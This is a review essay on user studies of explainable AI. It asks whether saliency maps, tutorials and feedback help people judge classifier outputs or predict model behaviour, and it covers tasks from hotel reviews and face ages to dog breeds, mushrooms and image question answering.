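Scores probably vary more between people when highlights are shown, since some rely on them and others ignore them. In *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2022) gave 100 workers ten highlighted hotel reviews each, and the workers' scores had a standard deviation of about 1.8 correct answers. Luck affects scores more on a shorter test, so this implies a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points on a test of 20 reviews.

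The difference between two groups of 80 then has a standard error of

√(2 × 15² / 80) ≈ 2.4 points.

In a comparison of two groups, an observed difference must be about twice its standard error to be statistically significant. Lai and colleagues compared six groups with one another, which required a larger difference because more comparisons create more chances of a false positive. The table gives the probability of detecting a true gain of five points.

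| Standard deviation of scores | Groups compared | Smallest significant difference | Chance of detecting a 5-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 points | 2 | 3.6 points | 79% |
| 11.5 points | 6 | 5.2 points | 45% |
| 15 points | 2 | 4.6 points | 56% |
| 15 points | 6 | 6.8 points | 23% |

At the wider spread, an experiment like the second one would fail to detect a five-point gain about three times out of four. Researchers would need around 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it in a simple comparison.

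The same arithmetic applies to the finding that adding labels, guidelines or the accuracy statement to signed highlights did not significantly raise accuracy. Any of them might have raised it by a few points. Lai and colleagues had predicted that some of these conditions would perform equally well, and they count the lack of a significant difference as support, but it is weak support with groups of 80.

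### Later tutorials

The study closest to a repeat of the first experiment had less encouraging results. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni gave each worker a pre-test of ten hotel reviews, then a tutorial of ten examples. As in the first experiment, workers guessed each answer before seeing the correct one, the model's prediction and the explanation. They then judged the pre-test reviews again, first without help and then with highlights but no predicted label. One group of 25 saw red and green highlights from a linear classifier much like the original one. The other three groups saw explanations based on word patterns, such as "my" closely followed by "I".

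| Explanation | Before the tutorial | After it, no help | After it, with highlights | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 5.68 | 5.12 | 6.56 | 9.40 |
| Word patterns | 5.64 | 5.68 | 6.56 | 8.20 |
| Grouped patterns | 5.40 | 5.60 | 6.56 | 8.20 |
| Grouped patterns, expandable | 5.24 | 5.44 | 6.76 | 8.20 |

No group improved significantly after the tutorial alone, and the average score across all 100 people went from 5.49 to 5.46 out of 10. With that many people, a true gain of more than about 0.4 points would be surprising. However, the design may have worked against the tutorial. Workers were looking at reviews they had already judged, with their earlier answers in view, and people tend to stick to what they have said. In the original experiment, participants had not seen the test reviews before.

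The highlights significantly raised accuracy in every group. Everyone had taken the tutorial and was judging the same ten reviews for the third time, so it is unclear how much of this gain depended on training. Some workers used a shortcut that required no training. One worker, who got eight out of ten right, was asked how they recognised a deceptive review and answered, "If it has more red than green".

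More recent work on text has moved towards explanations in words. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) compares highlights with explanations written by a language model, in a fake-review study with 166 participants. The two conditions differ in the type of explanation, so the comparison helps decide what to show people, not how to train them. *Show, Don't TELL* (2026) presents a detector of AI-generated text that gives detailed reasons for its verdicts, and suggests that people could use it to get better at detecting such text themselves. This suggestion builds on earlier findings that trained people can be accurate, and is much the same as the hope in 2020 that people could learn from coloured words.

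A study of medical scans made the comparison missing from the hotel studies. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 336 medical trainees in China to judge whether lung nodules were malignant. All of them attended a one-hour lecture and then a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases, with or without an AI system's annotations. They then judged 30 scans, with or without the system's help. Both the annotations and the help were assigned at random.

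| | No AI during the test | AI during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop without AI | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| Workshop with AI | 71.0% | 81.3% |

Training with the AI annotations raised accuracy by 3.2 points for trainees who then worked alone and by 5.8 points for those who saw the system's predictions. Both gains are statistically significant, so the training still helped when predictions were shown. The 2.6-point difference between them is about one and a half times its standard error, which is not enough to conclude that the training works better with predictions.

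The gain came almost entirely from accepting more of the system's correct predictions. Trainees from the AI workshop rejected 15.5% of these, compared with 22.8% for the others, while both groups rejected about two thirds of its wrong predictions. The AI workshop trainees were still slightly less accurate than the system, which was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

The workshop is good evidence that teaching can help people who are also shown a model's prediction, but it isn't evidence about reading saliency maps. Its annotations were a green outline around the nodule, the estimated probability of cancer and seven measurements, such as the nodule's size and density. The outline shows where the nodule is, not which parts of the scan influenced the prediction. A doctor can reason about the measurements, whereas the trainees on the hotel task had to work with words such as "be" and "that".

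## Did instruction in reading maps improve judgements about images?

People know far more about faces, objects and animals than about the vocabulary of fake hotel reviews. Saliency maps should therefore be more likely to help with photographs, because viewers can compare the highlighted regions with what they already know. Most experiments with photographs gave every participant the same brief instructions, so they measure only how maps affect people with that amount of preparation. Few experiments varied the instructions.

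### Guessing ages from faces

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 Mechanical Turk workers to guess people's ages from photographs of their faces. Each of the 13 conditions had about 80 workers, who made about ten guesses apiece.

The neural network that supplied the predictions was about as good at this task as people are, coming closer than earlier human guesses 47% of the time across the whole collection. Chu and colleagues picked the photographs so that the network had beaten the earlier guesses on half of them and lost on the rest. Someone who knew when to believe the network could have done much better than the network alone, whereas in the hotel task even an ideal judge could have added little to the classifier's answers.

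The maps came from Integrated Gradients and were unsigned, so a wrinkle marked in red might have raised or lowered the predicted age. Workers who saw maps beside predictions got a short guide to reading the maps and were asked to take them into account.

One group got a fuller lesson in reading the maps but didn't see the model's predictions. Before they started, these workers saw a grid of sample maps and read that the most important regions were the areas around the eyes and lines anywhere on the face, followed by the areas around the mouth and nose. A reminder appeared with every photograph. Chu and colleagues had worked out this ranking by going through 200 maps by hand.

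| Shown with the photograph | Average error (years) | Adjusted change from no help |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 | – |
| Map from the network | 9.7 | −0.5 |
| Map from a less accurate network | 10.2 | +0.2 |
| Lesson with sample maps, and reminders | 9.4 | −1.2 |
| Prediction | 8.4 | −1.8 |
| Prediction and sound map | 8.0 | −2.2 |
| Prediction and spurious map | 8.5 | −1.9 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 | −1.6 |
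| Prediction shown as a range of ages | 8.0 | −2.2 |

The last column adjusts for the age of the person in the photograph and for differences between workers and between photographs. The network's average error on these photographs was 8.5 years.

The lesson reduced the error by an estimated 1.2 years, a statistically significant reduction and about two thirds as large as the one from showing workers the model's prediction. Workers who saw a map of each photograph but had no lesson did not improve significantly. General facts about what matters in a face may therefore be more useful than a separate map for every face, although the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap widely.

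This result calls for some caution because, without the adjustment, the lesson lowered the average error by only 0.6 years. It is also unclear whether the sample maps helped, because no group got the written advice without them. Advice to look closely at the lines around someone's eyes might help even people who have never seen a saliency map. The hotel guidelines worked in much the same way without any maps.

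### Sound, spurious and random maps

Three groups saw the same predictions with different maps. The sound maps came from the network that made the predictions. The spurious maps came from another network, which Chu and colleagues had trained on photographs with backgrounds darkened or brightened according to the person's age. These maps often marked the background as well as the face. The random maps marked patches near the edge of the picture instead of the face. Anyone reading the maps should have trusted a prediction less when its map marked areas outside the face.

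Workers' errors varied little with the quality of the maps. The average errors were in the expected order, at 8.0 years with sound maps, 8.5 with spurious ones and 8.7 with random ones, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Two other groups saw the faulty maps without a statement of the network's accuracy. Their errors were 8.2 years with spurious maps and 8.0 with random ones, the same as with sound maps.

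Trust also changed little. Workers with sound maps gave answers about 0.4 years closer to the model's prediction than people who saw only the prediction, and those with faulty maps gave answers about 0.5 years further away, but neither change was significant. Workers rated the sound maps 5.4 out of 7 for being easy to understand and reasonable, and the random maps 4.7. One worker who saw random maps noticed that the network seemed bad at finding faces, but wrote that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

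This response was reasonable, because the predictions were equally good in all three groups and a worker who ignored a random map lost nothing. The more worrying result is that seeing the prediction raised the error by 1.1 years in cases where people guessed well and the network did badly. A sound map beside the prediction did not change this increase.

Chu and colleagues had planned the experiment to detect differences of one year, so it could easily have missed a benefit of a few months. Still, the workers' comments suggest why any benefit might be small. The workers looked at the highlighted wrinkles but could not use them to improve their guesses. Müller makes a similar point about this experiment in her review, where she says that people probably knew where to look and that the hard part was estimating age from the wrinkles.

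The workers had apparently not found the best way to combine their own judgement with the network's predictions. Chu and colleagues fitted a decision tree, a set of simple if-then rules, that combined the workers' answers with those predictions. In the group with sound maps, the tree's average error was 6.3 years, compared with 8.0 for the workers. The results of such trees varied a lot between conditions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

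Chu and colleagues accept that extensive training might have changed their results. They add, citing both hotel-review studies, that earlier training in reading saliency maps did not improve performance when people also saw the model's predictions. But neither study compared trained and untrained people who saw predictions. The age experiment did not make this comparison either, because the only group given the lesson saw no predictions.

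### Objects and dog breeds

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked people a simpler question, whether a classifier had labelled a photograph correctly. Participants saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence in that label. One experiment, with 161 people, used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, about half of which are man-made objects. The other, with 159 people, used photographs of 120 dog breeds.

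Every participant got the same instruction. They answered five practice questions, learned the correct answer after each one and saw notes explaining every part of the screen. Before each test question, they also read a short definition of the predicted category and saw three photographs of it. Because there was no untrained group for comparison, the experiments cannot show whether this preparation helped, only how people used maps after receiving it.

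One group saw only the label and the confidence score. Two groups also saw a map of the classifier's evidence, made either with Grad-CAM or with Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the classifier's confidence in its label. Another group saw a map from a separate program that marks the most noticeable object in any picture without using the classifier. The last group saw three similar training photographs from the predicted category instead of a map.

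Nguyen and colleagues compared people with an automatic rule that accepts the label if the confidence is above a fixed threshold and rejects it otherwise. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, this rule was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and people with maps were right up to 88.8% of the time.

People and the classifier together thus did better than the classifier alone, and maps seem to have added to the gain. However, all three kinds of map beat the rule by about six to eight points, including the kind unrelated to the classifier. Information about the classifier in the maps can therefore account for only about two points. Perhaps any mark on the main object helps people check whether the object fits the label.

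The results for dogs were worse. The table gives accuracy on an ordinary mix of dog photographs, in which most labels are right, and on the test photographs, in which two thirds of the labels were wrong. Half of those wrong labels were on adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to fool the classifier. The last two columns exclude the adversarial images.

| Shown with the label | Ordinary mix | Test photographs | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected |
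|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 76.5% | 61.7% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Score and Grad-CAM | about 80% | 60.6% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Score and Extremal Perturbation | about 76% | 56.7% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
| Score and most noticeable object | about 75% | 61.7% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
| Score and three similar photographs | 82.9% | 57.2% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

The three approximate figures are estimates from the accuracy that Nguyen and colleagues give for easy, medium and hard photographs.

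The classifier alone, using the threshold rule, was right on 81.1% of the ordinary mix, and people with maps did worse. People with only the confidence score also did worse than the classifier, by almost five points, so the maps are not the main reason. If the estimates are right, Grad-CAM made up for most of that shortfall.

Most of the loss came from rejecting correct labels. In about 71% of the ordinary dog photographs, the label was right and the classifier's confidence was at least 80%. The rule accepts all of these. People who saw only the score rejected 13% of them, which lowered their overall accuracy by more than nine points. The rejection rate was about 10% with Grad-CAM and under 3% with similar photographs.

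Nguyen and colleagues suggest that most participants knew too little about dogs to improve on the classifier. This is plausible even though participants did no better on breeds they said they knew, because someone can have heard of a Gordon setter without being able to tell it from a Bernese mountain dog. The maps did not show participants what to look for either, since they often marked a large part of the dog's body without singling out the feature that distinguishes its breed.

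People who saw similar photographs had the best result on the ordinary mix but one of the worst on the test photographs, where they did significantly worse than people who saw only the score. People accepted more labels when they had similar photographs, which helps when most labels are right and hurts when most are wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine-learning researchers on ImageNet photographs. The five who used Grad-CAM got 68.0% right, and the six who used similar photographs got 76.7%. Members of the general public, tested on a similar mix of ordinary and adversarial images, got 72.6% right with Grad-CAM and 76.1% with similar photographs. Five people are too few to show that experts do worse with maps. But the researchers already understood Grad-CAM far better than anyone could from five practice questions, and there is no sign that this knowledge improved their judgements.

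### The pattern across 68 studies

Of the 68 user studies in Müller's review, 47 compared saliency maps with a condition that had no explanation. She found at least one benefit in 26 of these studies, at least one null result in 33 and at least one harm in 14. The counts add up to more than 47 because a study could have several outcomes, such as a benefit when the classifier was right and harm when it was wrong. The counts don't account for the size of the effects or the quality of the studies, and only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis.

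Müller found no convincing evidence that maps help people recognise everyday objects. In some of the studies that reported a benefit, people with maps only did better than random guessing, which is a very low standard.

Maps usually did not help professionals either. Müller cites three studies of medical images in which maps generally did not improve on help without explanations, and a fourth in which they did not help experts identify mines in sonar images. In one of the medical studies, Sayres and colleagues (2019) found that maps made doctors more accurate when the disease was present but led them to diagnose it in healthy patients. A doctor may well feel some pressure to find something if the map marks a spot on every scan.

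Müller's review contains little about training. She sorted the results by features of the task, the classifier, the map, the images, the people and the comparison, but not by instruction in reading maps. Seven studies varied how much training people had received, to see whether maps helped them learn to tell similar categories apart.

Expertise has been studied almost as little. Only six of the 68 studies used experts in the subject of the images, and only one compared levels of expertise. In that study, Famiglini and colleagues (2024) asked radiologists to look for bone fractures. The more expert radiologists did better with detailed maps than with coarse ones. Detail mattered less for the less expert ones, but they did better with an ordinary heatmap than with one that used red or blue to show whether the classifier had found a fracture. People probably need to know a lot about an image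 before they can use fine detail in a map of it, but this is a single study.

*Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports a more encouraging result. Its two preregistered experiments in visual inspection, one in manufacturing and one in medicine, compared experts who saw only an AI system's predictions with experts who also saw heatmaps. In the manufacturing experiment, workers from an electronics factory made 9,600 judgements about whether products were defective.

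This fits Müller's main explanation for the mixed results, which is that maps are most useful when the hard part is finding where to look. An experienced inspector may recognise a bad solder joint as soon as they look at the right part of the board. By contrast, people can find the wrinkles on a face without help, and a box around a dog's head does not show which breed it is. In older research on inspection tasks, correct highlights consistently improved people's performance and misplaced ones made it worse, which supports this view. The factory workers' existing skill may therefore have helped them use the maps in a way that a tutorial could not.

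### Lessons assigned at random

Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, came closer to the missing comparison. They sent 410 people on a virtual mushroom hunt to pick edible mushrooms and leave poisonous ones. Everyone had an app that showed an AI system's classification of each mushroom. They randomly assigned half of the participants to also see explanations, which combined maps with example photographs. Independently, they randomly assigned half to receive extra information about how the AI worked.

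The lesson in reading saliency maps had no detectable effect on performance, and neither did people's prior knowledge of mushrooms or AI. People who were shown explanations did make better decisions and trusted the AI more appropriately.

In the hotel study, the tutorials raised unaided accuracy by about five points, or roughly 0.4 of the standard deviation between people. This experiment had about 205 people on each side of the comparison, so it would almost certainly have detected a benefit of that relative size. Even if the lesson had helped only the half who saw maps and examples, a comparison within that half would probably have detected the benefit.

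Leichtmann and colleagues' lesson, however, explained how the AI worked rather than having people practise on maps and find out which answers were right. In a workshop by He and colleagues, medical trainees studied real cases with an AI system's annotations, and this training did improve the decisions they made when predictions were shown. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the better result to practice, but someone designing a course would do well to start with worked cases instead of a lecture on neural networks.

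The maps may also have contributed little to the benefit of the explanations, because the same people saw example photographs. In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) tested the two separately in another mushroom experiment with 501 people. One group saw Grad-CAM maps, another saw the most similar training photographs, and another saw the concepts that parts of the network respond to. Similar photographs improved decisions the most overall, although results varied by mushroom. The explanations helped most when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or believe a correct one.

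Showing people similar photographs also worked well in Nguyen and colleagues' study, and it requires very little instruction. Anyone can compare the mushroom in front of them with three others, but to use a saliency map of it, they must know what the marked part should look like in edible and poisonous species.

### Maps as teaching aids

The most consistent benefit for judgements about images comes from a different use of maps, as feedback while people learn categories. In these studies, novices learn to tell similar things apart, such as species of butterfly, and then take a test without maps. The maps shown during the lessons highlight the regions that distinguish one category from another. In both publications Müller cites on this, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018) and Wang and Vasconcelos (2023), learners whose feedback included maps were more accurate in the later test.

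This kind of learner needs the map to show them which part of a wing to look at, but does not have to understand the classifier. After enough examples, they can recognise the pattern without the map. Similarly, the lesson in Chu and colleagues' experiment directed people to the lines on a face, and the hotel tutorials taught them that "my" and "Chicago" suggest a fake review.

This method suits butterflies better than hotel reviews because a spot on a wing is easy to see once someone has pointed it out, and it means the same thing on the next butterfly. Müller expects maps to be most useful for teaching when the distinguishing features are in one place and differ clearly between categories, but are not obvious to a beginner. The classifier must also be right, since a map of a wrong prediction can draw attention to the wrong feature.

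The choice of examples also seems to matter. Both publications combined maps with methods for choosing which images a learner sees, and the combination worked better than maps alone. In the hotel experiments, however, choosing the examples made no visible difference.

Learners in Wang and Vasconcelos's work also did better with real maps than with randomly chosen regions of the image. This is stronger evidence that a map's content matters than the experiments on ages or hotel reviews provide, since random highlights in those experiments were nearly as good as real ones when people also saw a prediction. In a test without the classifier, learners have no prediction to follow, so they can do better only if they have learned something about the butterflies.

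## Can people learn to predict a model from its saliency maps?

Researchers use simulation tasks to test whether saliency maps teach people about the model itself, and not just about butterflies or hotel reviews. Participants study some of a model's predictions and then predict its answers on new cases. This is the fairest test of map reading because a map gives information about the model's answer, and participants are scored on whether they predict that answer. When the task is to judge a hotel review instead, someone can do well by copying the predicted label or knowing a lot about hotels, without understanding the map.

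A fair test has to hide the model's answer, and usually the saliency map for the test case too, because the map can reveal the answer. One worker in the hotel studies just checked whether a review had more red than green. Colin, Fel and colleagues point out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022) that a map that only encoded the prediction would get a perfect score without helping anyone understand the model.

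Accurate models cause another problem. If a classifier nearly always recognises cats, people can predict it nearly perfectly by saying "cat" whenever they see one. Researchers therefore include many cases that the model gets wrong.

These precautions make the test harder because participants have to apply what they learned to new cases. A low score might therefore mean that they read the maps correctly but could not generalise from them.

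### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 Mechanical Turk workers for three simulation tasks. Everyone first practiced working out a model's rule from maps, then took a quiz on the instructions. The researchers excluded anyone who made a mistake in either or later failed an attention check, which left about 240 people per task, or about 30 in each of eight groups. Because everyone practiced, the experiment tests how maps affect people who have had a short lesson but can't isolate the effect of the lesson itself.

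Workers then saw five images with the model's predictions and had to predict its answers on seven new images without maps. They did this three times, for a total of 15 training images. During each test they could look back at the latest five, so the task depended less on memory. One group trained without maps, and six groups each saw maps made by a different method. The last group saw maps that marked whatever stood out in the picture and had nothing to do with the model.

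The score for a method after K training images is

Utility-K = (accuracy of people trained on K images with maps) / (accuracy of people trained on K images without maps)

where accuracy means the share of the model's answers that people predicted correctly. The overall score works out as the average over the three rounds. For example, people who trained with Grad-CAM maps on the first task predicted 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the answers in the three rounds, compared with 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% for people without maps. The ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, so the overall score is 1.34. A score of 1 means that the maps made no difference.

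The first task used a biased classifier like the one Ribeiro and colleagues trained to tell wolves from huskies by the background. In the second, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape, so participants had to find its cues in the veins or edges. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, which the network often confuses. In the wolf and fox tasks, half of the model's answers were wrong, so anyone who just named the animal correctly would score 50%.

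| Maps seen in training | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion (covering one patch at a time) | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
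| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over training without maps.

Saliency maps helped people a lot on the wolf task, where the model's rule was simple but unexpected. They helped somewhat on the leaf task and not at all on the fox task. The best method also varied by task. Colin and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's large blobs highlight a snowy background well but are too coarse for the edge of a leaf, while plain gradients pick out fine details but look like noise when the cue is a whole background.

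### Where to look and what to see there

Colin and colleagues considered three explanations for why the maps failed on the fox task. One was that the maps might not reflect what the network used. To check this, they deleted the most highlighted pixels and measured how far the network's score fell, but the results did not explain the failure. Another was that the maps might be too complicated. The researchers estimated complexity from how well the maps compressed as image files, and the fox maps were not significantly more complex than the others.

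Their preferred explanation is that a map shows which parts of an image the network used, but not what it detected in them. If the network tells two animals apart by their ears, a map can highlight the ears of both, but the viewer still doesn't know whether to look for a pointed tip or a broad base. In the wolf task, the highlighted areas look different because one shows snow and the other grass. Colin and colleagues compared the most highlighted patches from the two categories in each task, using a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. The maps tended to help less when the patches looked more alike, and the fox patches were generally the most alike.

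Similarity is a plausible explanation and fits the results for dog breeds, but it can't be the whole explanation. The patches that Integrated Gradients marked on the leaves were as similar as any on the foxes, and those maps still helped. Perhaps the network's mistakes on foxes follow no rule that a person could learn, in which case no display could teach people to predict them. This would fit the results of the group without maps, which never got above 62.2% on that task.

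### Noticing features without predicting answers

In an experiment with a less obviously biased network, maps helped only a little. For *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Beside each photograph, participants saw 12 similar ones with the network's results. The network had found the animal in six of these, missed it in three and reported an absent animal in the other three. Half of the participants also saw maps of the 12 examples, but nobody saw a map of the test photograph.

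People who saw saliency maps correctly predicted 60.7% of the model's results, compared with 55.1% for people who didn't. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one more correct prediction per 14 photographs.

The maps had a much larger effect on which features people said the network used. With maps, 83.9% of the features they named were things a map can highlight, such as ears, legs or a saddle. Without maps, the figure was 54.6%, and people more often mentioned the background, colours or image quality. This doesn't prove that people learned the right features from the maps, because the researchers counted any feature a map could highlight, whether or not the network used it. Maps can't highlight overall brightness or contrast, so they may even have led people to overlook these.

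Knowing that the legs matter is also not enough to predict the network's output for the next photograph, where the horse may be lying down or facing the camera. Alqaraawi and colleagues note that a map doesn't show how much the network's score would fall if the legs were hidden, or how the legs interact with other features.

Participants had particular trouble predicting the network's mistakes. They expected it to be right on 67.3% of the photographs, but it was right on only 42.9%. Across all groups, they correctly predicted 79.4% of its successes, 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. Participants who saw saliency maps appear to have predicted 49.2% of the false alarms and 43.8% of the misses, which would mean that nearly all of the maps' benefit came from cases where the network was wrong. However, the researchers warn that they did not design the study to compare successes,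 false alarms and misses.

### Learning from what the model does

People can also get to know a model without maps, by guessing its answers and finding out whether they were right. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) compared this feedback with maps. The model answered questions about photographs, a task called visual question answering (VQA). Each of 280 Mechanical Turk workers saw 100 photographs with the same question, such as "Is it raining?" Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer from a list of 1,000. During the first 50 photographs, some groups learned after each guess what the model had done. The table gives the results for the other 50, when nobody got feedback.

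| Task | No feedback in training | Feedback in training |
|---|---|---|
| Will the model be right? | 62.7% | about 75.8% |
| What will it answer? | 21.3% | 51.1% |

These are large gains from 50 examples, and the researchers picked the photographs at random, not for how instructive they were. Workers learned, for example, that the model usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed, and answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime". They learned more than these habits, since always giving the model's most common answer to each question would have scored only 31.4%.

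Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested Grad-CAM maps and the model's own attention maps, which marked parts of the picture and words in the question. Neither kind of map significantly improved people's performance on either task, with or without feedback.

The Grad-CAM maps probably contained some information about when the model would fail. A small neural network given the question and the map predicted failures with 73.1% accuracy, compared with 65% for one given the question and a summary of the image. People either couldn't extract this information or had already learned as much from the feedback. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the maps that weren't there.

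Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, got a similar result with a program that detects vehicles in street scenes. They tested 68 people before and after a training phase with 32 scenes, in which coloured boxes marked the program's correct detections, misses and false alarms. Half of the participants could also view saliency maps. After training, both groups predicted more of the false alarms and were better at judging whether covering part of a vehicle would change the program's output. The maps made no significant difference to either improvement, and neither group got better at predicting which vehicles the program would miss.

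This may be because the maps showed participants little that was new, much as with the wrinkles in the age experiment. Eye tracking showed that participants already looked at the regions that mattered to the program.

The improvement may be smaller than it seems. Qi and colleagues measured the share of real false alarms that people marked. After training, people marked more objects as false alarms overall, which would raise that share even if they were guessing. Everyone went through the training phase, so some of the improvement may also have come from practice with the test.

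In Colin and colleagues' leaf task, the three best kinds of map gave people a lead of about 13 percentage points over people without maps after five leaves. After 15 leaves, people without maps had partly caught up, and the lead was between 4 and 8 points. In the wolf task, Grad-CAM maps still gave people a lead of 21 points at the end. Maps may therefore mostly speed up learning when people would find the model's cue anyway, and make a lasting difference when the cue is somewhere they wouldn't think to look.

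### Maps that contained the answer

Experience with machine learning does not seem to solve the problem. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) analysed results from 42 people with this experience. In one task, participants chose which of two models was more likely to classify each photograph correctly. Both models were supposed to detect buses and trains, but one had learned from wrong labels and mostly detected cars. In the other task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change a model's answer.

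Some participants saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps, and others saw "oracle" maps, which the researchers drew by simple rules to be as helpful as possible. In the task with two models, the difference between the oracle maps always indicated the right choice. People who had these maps on screen during the test chose correctly 75.6% of the time, compared with 67.8% for people without maps. On the blurring task, where the oracle maps were helpful but didn't always reveal the answer, the figures were 68.1% and 56.9%.

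None of the maps produced a significant improvement, but this is weak evidence against them because each group had only about six people and the averages are uncertain by around ten points either way. The results for the oracle maps are more revealing. These maps encoded the right choice, yet people who saw them still got about a quarter of the answers wrong and interpreted the maps in widely different ways.

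Maps may have distracted people from the model's behaviour. In the blurring task, when the model predicted that there was no bus or train, its prediction tended to stay the same after blurring. Five of the six people without maps mentioned this pattern when they described the model, compared with three of the 24 who saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference, even with so few people. One participant with Grad-CAM maps decided that the model had trouble with vehicles seen at more than a 45-degree angle.

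### Changing the model's answer

People may learn some of a model's cues without being able to predict its answers. In the toy hotel review, someone who knows that "Chicago" is a cue can flip the classifier's answer by deleting the word, but they would have to weigh it against "location", "small" and "bathroom" to predict the original answer.

Arora and colleagues tested both abilities. Each of their 173 participants guessed the classifier's answer to a review, then tried to lower its confidence by editing the text. The edits could not change what the review said about the stay. For example, participants could replace "My husband and I" with "We", but they couldn't add a made-up complaint about rude staff. They worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews and saw the classifier's confidence change as they edited. The results for BERT were as follows.

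| Highlights in training | Answers guessed correctly | Fall in confidence during test | Answers flipped during test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 points | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 points | 7.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 points | 13.6% |
| Weights of a linear imitation | 60.5% | 14.9 points | 21.3% |
| The same, with a list of 40 words | 55.7% | 23.6 points | 31.6% |

None of the highlights significantly improved people's guesses, even though participants made an average of 7.5 edits per review and could see how the classifier responded to each one. Highlights didn't significantly help with a linear classifier either. People guessed its answers correctly 53.1% of the time without highlights and 54.5% with them.

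In the editing task, by contrast, people who trained with highlights and a list of the 20 strongest words for each label lowered BERT's confidence more than twice as much as people who trained without highlights, even though neither aid was available in the test. Combining highlights with the list was the only kind of help for BERT that had a clear benefit in the test. Without the list, the same highlights gave a smaller and less certain gain. The gain for the linear classifier was about three points and also uncertain. It is reported as significant at the 5% level in the main text but only at the 10% level in the table of results.

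The list probably helped because it showed the model's general patterns directly, while people using highlights have to work them out from one review at a time. About one in five edits involved a listed word, so participants used the list. A list of words is much closer to the written guidelines in the hotel tutorials than to a saliency map.

### Does predicting a model lead to better decisions?

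None of these experiments tested whether people who could predict a model also made better decisions with its help. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) measured both, but it tested the effect of showing a linear model's weights instead of saliency maps. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the model's help. Some saw the weight the model gave each feature, such as floor area, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but its predictions were the same in every group.

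In the main design, people guessed what price the model would predict for an apartment, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. Those who could see the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. However, they did not follow the model significantly more closely than other groups on ordinary apartments, where following it would have helped because it was more accurate than they were.

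Seeing the weights also made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the weights stayed closer to these bad predictions than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra information overwhelmed people and kept them from noticing the odd layout. In a later experiment, a note pointing out the unusual apartments essentially eliminated the difference.

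The result fits Chen and colleagues' argument about spotting errors. The weights show that each bathroom adds to the predicted price, but a person needs some knowledge of apartments to doubt that a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment adds as much. The experiments don't prove that being able to predict a model is useless, because the display that improved people's predictions also gave them more to look at, and this distraction may have hidden a benefit.

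Predicting when a model will fail should be more useful than predicting its answers in general, and onboarding aims to teach this skill. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' feedback improved it, but they left it to future work to test whether people and models then do better together. Their test also hid the model's answer because anyone who saw it could check it against the photograph, as *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) explains. Predicting failures would matter more to someone who can't make that check, such as a blind person asking what is in a picture.

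## Why does map reading add so little once the model's answer is shown?

Once people can see the model's answer, they most need to know when to reject it. With only two possible labels, a saliency map can improve their accuracy only by changing which predictions they accept, no matter how well they read the map.

### What accepting and rejecting can achieve

Let a be the model's accuracy, c the share of its correct predictions that people follow, and w the share of its wrong predictions that they follow. People answer correctly when they follow a correct prediction or reject a wrong one, so

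assisted accuracy = a·c + (1 − a)(1 − w)

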